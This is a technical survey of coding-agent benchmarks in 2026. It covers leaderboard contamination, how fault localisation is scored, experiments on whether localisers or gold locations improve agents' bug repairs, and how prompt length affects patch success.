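As of December 2026, no single benchmark has taken Verified's place in the leading laboratories' announcements. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes what this year's launches included. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it reported a score on Pro's public set, with a note about evidence of memorisation, and a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's results on Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and noted in a footnote that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems. Newer research has begun to use the replacements. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study of an Nvidia model, reports results on DeepSWE and Pro V2.

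The October results for Pro V2 show how high scores go with repaired tests and a sealed environment. The hard subset contains 51 of the 642 tasks.

| Model | Scaffold | Pro V2 | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
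| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so the benchmark cannot rank the best models, and better context could hardly raise their scores. An experiment could still detect harm from worse context, and weaker models' scores could rise or fall. The hard subset leaves more room for improvement, but Dan and colleagues chose it from tasks that several families of models had failed, so its scores don't indicate how hard ordinary bugs are.

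The repairs also do not rule out memorised fixes. The public fixes are older than the models, and a sealed environment cannot remove what a model learned in training. Some of the 99.4% may come from memorised fixes, but the published results are not enough to determine how much.

Ganhotra argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes the results of reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's audit of Pro does not meet this standard. OpenAI published the share of broken tasks but not a label for each task, so other researchers cannot recalculate older scores with the broken tasks removed.

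## How is finding the faulty code scored, and does finding it lead to a fix?

When an agent fails a task, the resolve rate does not show whether it searched in the wrong place or found the right code and wrote a bad patch. Researchers therefore also score fault localisation separately, by comparing the code a method identifies with the code the developers changed. Better localisation usually leads to more fixes in pipelines that write a patch from a fixed prompt. For recent agents, which can search the repository themselves, most experiments have found smaller gains, and the largest experiment found none.

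### From clues to locations

Some localisation methods search for code that matches the user's description of an issue, but that description often covers only a symptom. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report about a security hole in a user profile, where the fix belongs in a shared validation function that the report never mentions.

Other methods start from a failing test, which they can run to record the code it executes. The traditional approach, called spectrum-based localisation, treats a piece of code as suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly do not. Newer methods let a language model read the code that the failing test ran. A test is more precise than an issue, but it can lead to the wrong code. In one bug from Commons CSV, a Java library for reading tables, the test calls `CSVParser.parse()`, but the fault is in `CSVFormat.withHeader()`.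 Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 consistently overlooked `CSVFormat`, which the test does not call directly.

An agent can identify faulty code by naming a file, a function or a range of lines. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran their localiser on a Django issue in which a built-in check rejected a sort order that worked. The localiser named the file `django/db/models/base.py`, the function `_check_ordering()` and lines 1750 to 1751. With only the file name, an agent might have to search thousands of lines instead of two.

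### Scoring a ranked list

Most methods return a list with the most suspicious location first. Suppose that a gold patch changes three functions, `parse_date`, `format_date` and `to_utc`, and that a method returns these five:

| Rank | Function | Changed by the gold patch? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_config` | No |
| 2 | `parse_date` | Yes |
| 3 | `load_file` | No |
| 4 | `format_date` | Yes |
| 5 | `print_log` | No |

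Let *P* be the set of functions on the list, *G* the set that the gold patch changes, and *r* the rank of the first correct entry. The four common scores are:

- **Top-N** (also called Hit@N) is 1 if any of the first N entries is correct and 0 otherwise. Here Top-1 is 0, and Top-3 is 1.
- **Reciprocal rank** is 1/*r*, or 0 if the list has no correct entry. Here it is 1/2 = 0.5.
- **Recall** is |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of the correct functions that the method found. Here it is 2/3, or 67%.
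- **Precision** is |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|, the share of the list that is correct. Here it is 2/5, or 40%.

Researchers average each score over all the tasks in a benchmark. Some also report mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when a method ranks every correct location near the top. For one task, the score is the precision at the rank of each correct location, averaged over *G*, with missed locations counted as zero. The list above scores (1/2 + 2/4 + 0)/3 = 0.33.

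Papers don't all score Top-N accuracy the same way. Chen and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the first N entries include every correct location, so the list above would fail at any N. Ugare and Chandra report results both for finding at least one correct region and for finding all of them. For one set of Opus 4.5 predictions on 90 bugs, Top-5 accuracy was 68.9% when one region was enough and 47.8% when all were required.

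Scores depend just as much on whether they measure files or lines. On SWE-bench Verified, SHERLOC had an average recall of 81% for the first file on its list, but a recall of only 41% for its line ranges. A method with a high file-level score can therefore still miss many of the faulty lines.

### The main test collections

Research on failing tests relies heavily on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) used an early version with 357 bugs from five projects. The current version has 854 bugs from 17 projects, and *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) could run 827 of them without exhausting memory or time. According to *Learning How to Search* (2021), each bug comes with the faulty code, the fixed code, tests that expose the fault, and a list of the classes and lines that the fix changed.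 The two versions of the code must differ only by the minimum changes needed for the fix, so that the list excludes unrelated edits.

For issues, many researchers reuse SWE-bench and treat the files or functions changed in each gold patch as the correct answers. Chen and colleagues objected that 85% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite are bug reports and that models may have seen them in training. Their collection, LocBench, has 560 Python tasks: 242 bug reports, 150 feature requests, 139 performance problems and 29 security problems. The bug reports date from after October 2024. They left out any task whose patch changed more than five Python files or ten functions.

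*Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) is a set of six benchmarks that includes a bug localisation task, with 50 hand-checked issues each for Python, Java and Kotlin. Half of the fixes change one file, and the rest change two to ten. A method only has to name files. The best result in 2024 was a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.39, from GPT-4, which was given the issue and the list of file names.

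Small open models have since done well on the same tasks. Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026), in *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*, had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model pick files once from their paths and once from their source code, then merged the two lists. The first five files included at least one correct file on 89.3% of tasks. They also improved the file-finding stage of Agentless, the fixed pipeline described earlier, raising the share of Verified tasks with a correct file in the first six from 89.8% to 94.0%. They did not run the repair stage, so nobody knows how many more bugs this improvement would have fixed.

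### How LocAgent searches a codebase as a graph

LocAgent addresses the gap between symptom and cause by recording how the parts of a program connect. Before any search, it turns the repository into a graph whose points are directories, files, classes and functions. A link between two points shows that one contains, imports, calls or inherits from the other, so two functions in distant folders are neighbours if one calls the other. Chen and colleagues built LocAgent for Python only, and building the graph takes a few seconds per codebase.

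A language model then explores the graph with three tools. `SearchEntity` looks up a keyword, first among the names of functions and classes and then, if nothing matches, in the code itself. `TraverseGraph` starts from a chosen point and follows links of chosen types for a chosen number of steps. `RetrieveEntity` returns the full code of a function or class. Faced with an issue, the model:

1. picks keywords out of the report;
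2. matches them to code with `SearchEntity`;
3. works out a path from the place where the user would trigger the problem to the likely cause, by following links and reading code;
4. ranks the functions that probably need to change.

LocAgent repeats the process and scores each function based on its reciprocal rank in every run, so the functions that the model consistently ranks highly get the highest scores.

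Keyword search mattered more to LocAgent's results than the graph. With a small Qwen model, LocAgent found all the right functions within its first ten guesses on 71.5% of Lite tasks. That fell to 66.1% without the graph tool, `TraverseGraph`, and to 53.3% without the keyword search tool, `SearchEntity`. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the newer LocBench tasks, LocAgent scored 59.3% by the same measure, and OpenHands, a general coding agent with no graph, scored 59.1%.

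Chen and colleagues also passed LocAgent's answers to the repair stage of Agentless. Accuracy at finding functions rose from 58.4% to 73.4%, while the share of issues fixed on the first attempt rose from 26.3% to 27.9%. The share fixed within ten attempts rose from 33.6% to 37.6%, a relative improvement of 12%, which is the paper's headline figure.

### What happened when agents received the locations

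*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) is the largest test of whether localisation helps agents. It covers six recent localisation methods that use language models. LocAgent, CoSIL and OrcaLoca start from an issue, so Shi and colleagues ran them on the 500 tasks in Verified. CoSIL follows calls between modules and then between functions, while OrcaLoca ranks possible next search steps by priority. AutoFL, SoapFL and FlexFL start from a failing test, so the researchers ran them on the 854 bugs in Defects4J. AutoFL lets a model browse the code that the test covered, SoapFL narrows its search from files to functions, and FlexFL uses a model to re-rank code that older techniques flag as suspect.

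GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then attempted the repairs in mini-SWE-agent. Each model tried each bug four times, once without help and once with the output of each of the three relevant methods. The prompt presented this output as suspicious locations, but the agent could still read and edit anything in the repository. The total was (500 + 854) bugs × 4 runs × 3 models = 16,248 trajectories.

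Adding a method's output lowered the share of bugs repaired in 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model, by up to 4.45 percentage points. The one increase, for Gemini with CoSIL, was 0.40 percentage points, or two tasks out of 500.

This is good evidence that the methods did not help, but weaker evidence that they did harm. Only two of the 18 changes were statistically significant by the usual test, and neither was after Shi and colleagues corrected for making 18 comparisons. The 17 declines are also weaker evidence than declines in 17 separate experiments would be. Each model's unaided run on a benchmark is the baseline for three comparisons, so one baseline run that scored high by chance would make all three look like declines.

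Small changes in the number of bugs repaired also hid large changes in which bugs were repaired. With LocAgent's help, Gemini repaired 41 bugs that it had failed to repair without it, but failed to repair 44 that it had repaired without it. Shi and colleagues conclude that localisation changes which bugs an agent repairs. Some of those changes would surely appear if the agent tried again, but each setting was run only once, so we can't tell how many.

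The suggestions most likely didn't help because the agents hardly needed them. In 88.6% to 99.4% of runs without suggestions, the agents opened at least one file that the gold patch changes. With suggestions, they did so in 87.1% to 99.6% of runs. They reached that file sooner with suggestions in all 18 settings, but usually by no more than two steps. The agents may have relied partly on memory, since both benchmarks are old and public, and o3 could often name a faulty file in Verified without seeing any code. A localiser might help more on an unfamiliar codebase.

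Shi and colleagues grouped the bugs by how well each method had located them. Even when the first suggestion was correct, receiving suggestions changed the repair rate by only −2.6 to +1.7 points. These bugs were also easier to repair to begin with. Without any suggestions, Luna repaired 79.2% of the Defects4J bugs that AutoFL located at its first guess and 63.0% of those it missed. A study that only compared repair rates for well-located and badly located bugs would find a large gap and could wrongly credit the localiser for it.

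Lists of wrong locations did more harm. OrcaLoca, running with Luna, suggested no correct location for 106 Verified tasks. Luna resolved 60.4% of those tasks on its own, but 48.1% when given the wrong suggestions.

But agents often recovered after being pointed to the wrong files. In runs where none of the suggested files was correct and the agent opened one of them first, Shi and colleagues found that it later reached a correct file 34.8% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the setting. In a bug from Mockito, a Java testing library, the agent started at the suggested code and followed the chain of calls to the faulty assignment. Gemini was the weakest at this, recovering less than half the time on Defects4J.

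### Fewer tokens for the repair, more overall

Localisation did reduce the tokens agents used during repair in 16 of the 18 settings, because they explored the code less. But the localiser is also a language model, and its tokens cost money too. Each pair of figures in the table gives the change in repair tokens and then the change in total tokens, including the localiser's.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-v4 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
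|---|---|---|---|
| LocAgent | −11.1% / +32.0% | −31.3% / −16.4% | −29.9% / +42.8% |
| CoSIL | −0.4% / +101.2% | −13.9% / +16.6% | −12.8% / +20.7% |
| OrcaLoca | −6.5% / +129.8% | −21.0% / −12.9% | −15.5% / +3.8% |
| AutoFL | −14.5% / +0.6% | +9.8% / +16.7% | −13.7% / −1.7% |
| SoapFL | −13.6% / +7.4% | +4.7% / +12.1% | −10.5% / −2.2% |
| FlexFL | −16.0% / +12.2% | −3.4% / −0.8% | −6.1% / +0.9% |

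Total token use rose in 13 settings and fell in five. Luna had the worst result because it already used few tokens, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek on Verified, so a localiser could save little.

### What perfect locations are worth

Real localisers make mistakes, so Shi and colleagues also gave Luna information taken from the gold patch. They tried the names of the changed files, the names of the changed functions and classes (which they call symbols), and a description of the bug's cause. A model wrote each description after reading the gold patch, with instructions to leave out the location and the fix.

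They repeated the experiment on three more sets of tasks. One was Verified with issues that a model had rewritten to remove clues about the bug's location while keeping the reported behaviour. The others were SWE-bench Multimodal and 221 bugs from SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives Luna's resolve rate without guidance and the change in percentage points with each kind of guidance.

| Tasks | No help | Gold files | Gold symbols | Cause | Symbols and cause |
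|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 73.4% | +0.8 | +2.8 | +4.4 | +6.6 |
| Verified, clues removed | 68.4% | +4.0 | +4.6 | +7.0 | +13.0 |
| Multimodal | 33.3% | +1.3 | +1.9 | +6.7 | +8.8 |
| Pro, bugs only | 50.2% | +1.8 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

On the original Verified issues, a perfect list of files raised the resolve rate by 0.8 points, or four tasks, which is too few to distinguish from chance. In the table, Luna with symbols and cause resolved 81.4% of the tasks whose issues had been rewritten to remove clues and 80.0% of the originals. Removing clues should not help, so a gap of about a point is probably noise, unless the rewriting also made some issues clearer.

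The larger differences are easier to trust. Removing the clues lowered Luna's score by five points, and providing the gold files restored four of them. This suggests that many issues in Verified already help locate the faulty code by quoting an error message or naming a function. Perfect locations also reduced repair tokens more on the rewritten issues than on the originals. Gold files cut them by 35.9%, compared with 17.4%, and gold symbols by 39.2%, compared with 26.7%.

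*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) deleted information from complete bug reports and measured how often agents still fixed the bugs. Removing both the location clues and the suggested fixes reduced the odds of a successful repair to 0.42 times their previous value. An agent that would otherwise fix 70% of bugs would then fix about 50%. Removing the suggested fixes alone also lowered success, so the missing location clues account for only part of the loss.

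Knowing why the bug happens helped Luna more than knowing where it is, except on Pro. This fits with agents already being able to find the right file but not always understanding it. However, no real tool would have the gold patch to work from, and a description of the cause can also narrow down the fix. For example, if someone explains that a function fails because it never checks for empty text, the repair is fairly obvious. The gains are therefore best read as an upper limit on what a diagnosis could add.

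The gold patches for these 221 Pro tasks change 3.85 files on average, compared with 1.25 in Verified. Although the fixes are more spread out, supplying the gold symbols added only 3.6 points, or eight tasks. Supplying the cause as well brought no further improvement.

### Why the gold patch is an imperfect answer key

All of these scores count only the places that the developers changed as correct, though a bug can often be fixed elsewhere. The `first_word` function from the earlier example crashed at the line `return text.split()[0]`. A programmer could rewrite that line, or insert a check above it that returns an empty result when there are no words. Both repairs are correct, but the second changes no existing line.

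To measure how common this is, Shi and colleagues compared the successful patches in every case where the same model had repaired the same bug at least twice, with different guidance or none.

| | Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Successful patches changed different lines | 39.3% of 1,095 cases | 44.7% of 1,851 cases |
| Successful patches changed different files | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Gold patch only inserts lines | 20.0% of 500 tasks | 28.8% of 854 tasks |
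| Gold patch changes no existing function | 8.2% | 3.2% |

A localiser can therefore score zero even when the bug can be fixed at the location it suggests. Shi and colleagues also read 40 trajectories in which every suggested location was wrong according to the gold patch. In 23 of them, the agent still made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of those patches passed the tests.

Insertions cause a separate problem at line level, since the faulty code has no line to mark as the correct answer. Ugare and Chandra treat the point of insertion as a location, so a method gets credit for a range that includes it. At function level, Chen and colleagues dropped 26 of the 300 Lite tasks because the tasks' gold patches changed no existing function. This simplifies scoring but leaves out repairs that a real agent would have to make.

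File-level scores are affected least, because successful patches for the same bug usually change the same files, though about one case in nine on Verified involved different files. The same doubt applies to gold-file recall, which later sections use to judge shortened contexts.

### Where better localisation did produce more fixes

The clearest gains appear in systems that cannot search again once they start writing the patch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, tested three such pipelines with DeepSeek-V3 on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite: Agentless; KGCompass, which ranks functions using a graph of the repository; and ExpeRepair, which uses a memory of past repairs. They added the files and line ranges from the gold patch, but not its new code, to each pipeline's list of suspected locations, then let the pipeline build its prompt as usual.

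| Pipeline | Own localisation | Gold locations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 28.0% | 40.3% | +12.3 |
| KGCompass | 29.3% | 43.0% | +13.7 |
| ExpeRepair | 32.7% | 39.0% | +6.3 |

When Agentless searched for the faulty lines itself and missed them, it resolved 1.2% of the issues. ExpeRepair resolved none. An agent sent to the wrong file can follow a function call to the right one, but a pipeline can only use what is in its prompt. This difference alone could explain why localisation helps a pipeline so much more than an agent.

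More than half of the issues remained unsolved even with perfect locations. Among tasks where a pipeline found some of the right lines without help, it resolved only 35% to 46%. *BLAgent* (2026) reported a similar result with its own localiser, which ranked a correct file first on almost 80% of Lite tasks but led to a repair on only about 38%.

The way a pipeline presents the code also matters. In a follow-up experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave all three pipelines the same final repair step. Gold locations then raised Agentless's score only from 35.7% to 37.0%. When they also replaced its method of building the prompt with a shared one, it reached 51.0%. Some of the apparent benefit of localisation may therefore come from a better prompt.

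They also tested whether more information would help a pipeline that already had the gold locations. Each pipeline wrote ten patches per task, and a task counted as solved if any of them passed. Agentless solved 51.0% of tasks. Adding KGCompass's evidence about related code and discussions raised that to 60.7%. Adding filler text of the same length instead left the rate at 51.0%, and adding evidence from a different issue in the same repository lowered it to 49.3%. The extra material helped because it was relevant, which agrees with the gains Shi and colleagues saw from describing the cause.

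Ugare and Chandra's results bear on whether exploring the code helps a model find the fault. They gave Opus 4.5 a failing Defects4J test, either with all the relevant source code in one prompt or with tools to read files one at a time. They also tried a template that made the model state its assumptions, trace the program's path and draw a formal conclusion. With the template, the model found every faulty region within five guesses on 63.9% of bugs when it got the code in one prompt and on 72.1% when it could explore.

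The sample is small, and the percentages match fractions of 36 bugs for the single prompt and 43 for exploring, so the two groups may not be the same. On a larger sample of 90 bugs, the template raised Opus 4.5's score from 43.3% to 47.8%, a gain of four bugs, but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's. None of these experiments had the agents repair the bugs. The results support the idea that agents are good at finding code themselves, so an outside localiser may add little.

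### Agents that did benefit

Two studies of agents found clearer benefits than Shi and colleagues did. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) used the same benchmark, Verified, and a scaffold based on mini-SWE-agent. Small models listed the likely files, and three larger open models received the lists. The resolve rate rose by 2.0 to 6.2 points. With gold files it rose by 6.6 to 9.2 points, a significant gain for all three models, compared with the 0.8 points that Shi and colleagues measured with Luna.

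Weaker repair models may be part of the explanation, but they cannot be all of it. Without help, the three models resolved between 37.4% and 53.4% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for Luna. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini resolved about 58% without help, not far above the best of these three, yet real localisers barely helped it. Shi and colleagues did not test Gemini with gold files.

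The time limit may matter more. Al Awad and Ivanov stopped every run after 30 minutes and counted it as a failure if there was no valid patch. Their unaided agents took between 11 and 16 minutes on average, so some runs must have come close to the limit. Gold files shortened runs by about two and a half minutes, and Al Awad and Ivanov suggest that hints helped one model, GLM-4.7, finish tasks that would otherwise have timed out. Shi and colleagues instead allowed up to 250 steps and $3 per bug, so that few runs would end early. Comparing runs with and without the time limit would settle the question, but neither group did this.

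Tamoyan and colleagues used SHERLOC to give agents the location of each suspicious passage, along with its probable cause, a suggested solution, and a list of related code and tests. When they passed this to SWE-agent and OpenHands with five different models, scores on Verified rose by an average of 4.4 points. (The paper's headline figure of 5.95 takes the better of two versions for each agent-model pairing after seeing the results.) Agents that were worse at finding files gained more. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the location because agents received both, but Luna's results with the cause alone suggest that the diagnosis accounts for much of the gain.

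Giving an agent the correct file names also helped little on less familiar code. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) reports the same kind of test on Phoenix-bench, a benchmark of hardware-design code. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, solved 38.6% of tasks without the list of gold files and 39.9% with it. With the list, it solved 120 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 113 it had previously solved. One proposed explanation is that the agent took the list as an instruction to edit those files, even where the code was already fine.

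| Study | What wrote the patch | Guidance | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed pipelines | Gold files and lines | +6.3 to +13.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed pipeline | LocAgent's locations | +1.6 |
| Al Awad and Ivanov | Agents with 30 minutes | Gold files | +6.6 to +9.2 |
| Al Awad and Ivanov | Agents with 30 minutes | Predicted files | +2.0 to +6.2 |
| Tamoyan and colleagues | Agents | Predicted lines and diagnosis | +4.4 on average |
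| Shi and colleagues | Agents | Predicted locations | −4.45 to +0.40 |
| Shi and colleagues | Agent (Luna) | Gold files | +0.8 to +4.0 |
| *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* | Agent (Claude Code) | Gold files | +1.4 |

These results suggest that giving a system the location of the faulty code helps most when the system has no other way to find it, because it cannot search, has too little time or is working from an issue with no clues. Shi and colleagues propose calling a localiser only in such cases, for instance when an agent seems to be lost. They did not test this idea, and every study in the table supplied its guidance before the repair began.

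## What happens when a model receives a large part of the repository in one prompt?

A model that accepts a million tokens could read most of a repository at once instead of searching for the faulty code. Experiments since 2023 have mostly found that models fix fewer bugs from very long prompts than from shorter ones that contain the same essential files. Estimates of the loss range from a few percentage points to nearly all the bugs a model would otherwise fix. Part of that variation comes from how researchers asked for the patch, which has little to do with prompt length.

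A model's accepted context length is the size of its context window. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger window would hold all of *War and Peace*, which the paper estimates at about 753,000 tokens. A model's usable context length is the longest prompt at which it still does a task about as well as it would with a short prompt containing the same necessary information. Developers publish the accepted length, but the usable length has to be measured in experiments and can vary widely between tasks.

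### More of the right files, fewer fixes

In the original SWE-bench experiments, Jimenez and colleagues chose files with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks a file higher if it contains more of the issue's words, especially rare ones. They added files in rank order until the prompt reached a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens, then asked each model for a patch.

| Context limit | Gold-file recall | Tasks with every gold file | Claude 2 resolved | SWE-Llama 13b resolved |
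|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 26.1% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 39.8% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
| 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 45.9% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

Gold-file recall, the share of the files changed by the gold patch that appear in the context, rose by more than 21 points between the shortest and longest prompts. Claude 2 still solved fewer tasks with the longest prompts, 28 compared with 45. SWE-Llama, an open model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained to write patches, solved none with the longest prompts. Its decline is weaker evidence, because its training examples contained only files that needed editing and never exceeded 30,000 tokens, while the longest prompts had 50,000 tokens and were full of irrelevant files.

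Jimenez and colleagues then skipped the search and gave Claude 2 the gold files, and it resolved 4.8% of the tasks. When they cut those files down to the edited lines, with 15 lines of surrounding code on each side, it resolved 5.9%. They concluded that extra code distracted the models, which were bad at finding the faulty passage in a long prompt. In 2023 this suggested that a larger context window would not help much by itself, and that choosing the right code mattered more.

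The keyword-search result supports that conclusion better than the cut-file result does. Cutting a file down to the lines around the developers' edit shortens the prompt, but it also reveals where the fault is. If the developers changed one line, the model sees 31 lines with the fault in the middle. The gain from cutting files was also small, at about 26 tasks out of 2,294.

A recent version of the test has the same difficulty. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gold files for 70 Verified tasks that each required changes to several files. The model resolved 27% of the tasks when given the whole files, which averaged about 25,000 tokens, and 36% when given only the code around the edits. That difference of six tasks could be chance, and Sam-Bodden acknowledges that the shorter version hints at where to edit.

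### Padding the prompt up to a million tokens

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of prompt length without depending on a search tool. In its repair half, LongSWE-Bench, every prompt contains the issue, the files that the developers changed, and enough randomly chosen files from the same repository to reach one of six lengths, from 32,000 tokens to one million. A 32,000-token prompt holds about eight files, and a million-token prompt holds about 200. LongSWE-Bench has 100 tasks at each length, from 61 Python repositories.

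Rando and colleagues checked every issue by hand and left out requests for new features. The model gets one attempt, with no tools, and must write a patch that `git apply` can apply. Unit tests then check whether the patch works. Each length has 100 tasks, so the percentages below are also numbers of tasks. A dash means there is no result at that length.

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
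|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 6% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Four open models did worse. Jamba 1.5 Large reached 3% at the shortest length, Llama 3.1 never exceeded 1%, and Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 4 Scout solved nothing at any length.

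Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at 32,000 tokens, but its score fell by a third when the prompt doubled to 64,000, and it had lost nearly all of its ability by 256,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to 256,000 tokens and then declined. On these figures, Gemini's usable length for repair was about a quarter of the million tokens it accepted.

The other half of LongCodeBench consists of multiple-choice questions about a repository, and longer prompts hurt accuracy much less there. Between 32,000 and a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 69.8%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 72.6% to 80.0%. These scores are all far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Evidently, a model can find and understand information in a million-token prompt and still fail to produce a working patch from it.

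The decline in repair scores may not be entirely due to length, because the tasks also differ at each length. The numbers of repositories used at the six lengths (12, 11, 11, 10, 10 and 7) add up to exactly 61, which suggests that no project appears at more than one length. If the projects used for the million-token prompts have harder bugs, scores will fall for that reason too. Harder bugs cannot easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped to 3% at 256,000 tokens while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24% on the same tasks, but they could explain some of Gemini's later decline.

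GPT-4.1 seems to have failed for a different reason. It scored 1% with eight files in the prompt and 2% with 200, so length made no difference. It also did much worse than its predecessor GPT-4o on the short prompts, although it was better at answering questions about code. It probably had trouble with some other part of the task, and the required patch format is an obvious candidate.

### Replacing the agent with one long prompt

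Another study from May 2025 with one of the same senior researchers, *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), reported much better results from long prompts. It argued that agents search a repository step by step because their designers assume an agent can see only part of its environment. In SWE-bench, however, all the files are available from the start, so a model with a large enough context window could read them and write the fix directly.

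Most of the codebases in SWE-bench Verified were still too large. With every file included, only 21.2% of the tasks fitted into the two million tokens that Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted. Removing tests, documentation, comments and files in other languages raised that to 85.0%. For the rest, and for the smaller window of Gemini 2.5 Pro, they used a simple filter:

1. The model sees the issue and the names of the repository's files and folders, and ranks them by relevance.
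2. A program adds files to the prompt in that order until the window is full. The files that needed changing were included for 98.8% of tasks.
3. The model explains where the fault probably is, copies out the relevant code, reasons about the repair and writes a patch, all in one response.

They collected eight such responses per task. They ran the project's existing tests and new tests written to reproduce the bug, then chose the most common of the remaining patches. For comparison, they ran the same models in the Agentless pipeline. They also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro in CodeAct, the agent from the OpenHands project, and took CodeAct's scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from published results.

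| Model | One long prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |

The long prompt beat both alternatives with both models. Part of its lead may come from how well each system suited Gemini. Agentless scored only 11.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues adapted it, and they describe no similar work on CodeAct. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger coding model, CodeAct scored 58.0%, well above either long-prompt result. The long prompts cost about $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Storing the processed codebase for reuse would lower the long-prompt cost to about $0.73 for later questions about the same codebase.

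These scores show that one prompt can replace an agent's search, but not that seeing the whole codebase helps the model write the patch. Jiang and colleagues tested a version in which Gemini 1.5 Pro read everything, picked six files, and then wrote the patch from those six alone. It scored 39.2%, slightly more than the 38.0% it got when it wrote the patch with everything in view.

They also ran the best-controlled test available of prompt length. They put the gold files at the front of the prompt and added other files behind them, keeping the tasks, model and necessary code the same. As the prompt grew from 100,000 tokens to a million, Gemini 1.5 Pro's resolve rate fell from 39% to 31%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 53% to 47%. In million-token prompts, the model resolved 32% of tasks when the gold files came first, 28% when they were scattered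 and 26% when they came last. All these tests used 100 randomly chosen Verified tasks, so the differences are between two and eight tasks. The results agree with LongCodeBench that longer prompts hurt, but here a tenfold increase in length reduced the number of fixes by about a fifth.

### Why the same model scored 7% and 51%

Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 7% of LongCodeBench's million-token tasks, but it resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified when Jiang and colleagues gave it prompts of up to a million tokens. Their extra attempts at each task don't account for the difference, since the model still resolved 51% of a 100-task sample when they skipped the final selection among attempts.

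The tasks partly explain this result, because the issues in SWE-bench Verified are clearly described and models may have memorised the fixes. A model that can already identify the faulty file is also less likely to miss the relevant code in a long prompt.

The instructions probably matter just as much. LongCodeBench prompts the model only for a patch, while Jiang and colleagues tell the model to reason before writing one. When they removed that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on their 100-task sample fell from 32% to 9%, close to the 1% to 6% it scored on LongCodeBench. With another version of the prompt, the score fell four points when they removed the step in which the model copies out the relevant code, and five points when they left comments in the code.

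The two studies also asked for patches in different formats. LongCodeBench requires a unified diff, the standard patch format, which states line numbers and line counts. Here is a correct one for the `first_word` function from earlier, which crashed on empty text:

```
--- a/words.py
+++ b/words.py
@@ -1,2 +1,4 @@
 def first_word(text):
+    if not text.split():
+        return ""
     return text.split()[0]
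```

The header line, which begins with `@@`, means that the edited passage starts at line 1 and grows from two lines to four. If a model writes 3 instead of 4, `git apply` rejects the patch as corrupt, even though the code in it is right. Because the header comes before the edit, a model has to give the passage's new length before writing the passage. In a long file, it also has to know the starting line, but source code in a prompt usually has no line numbers.

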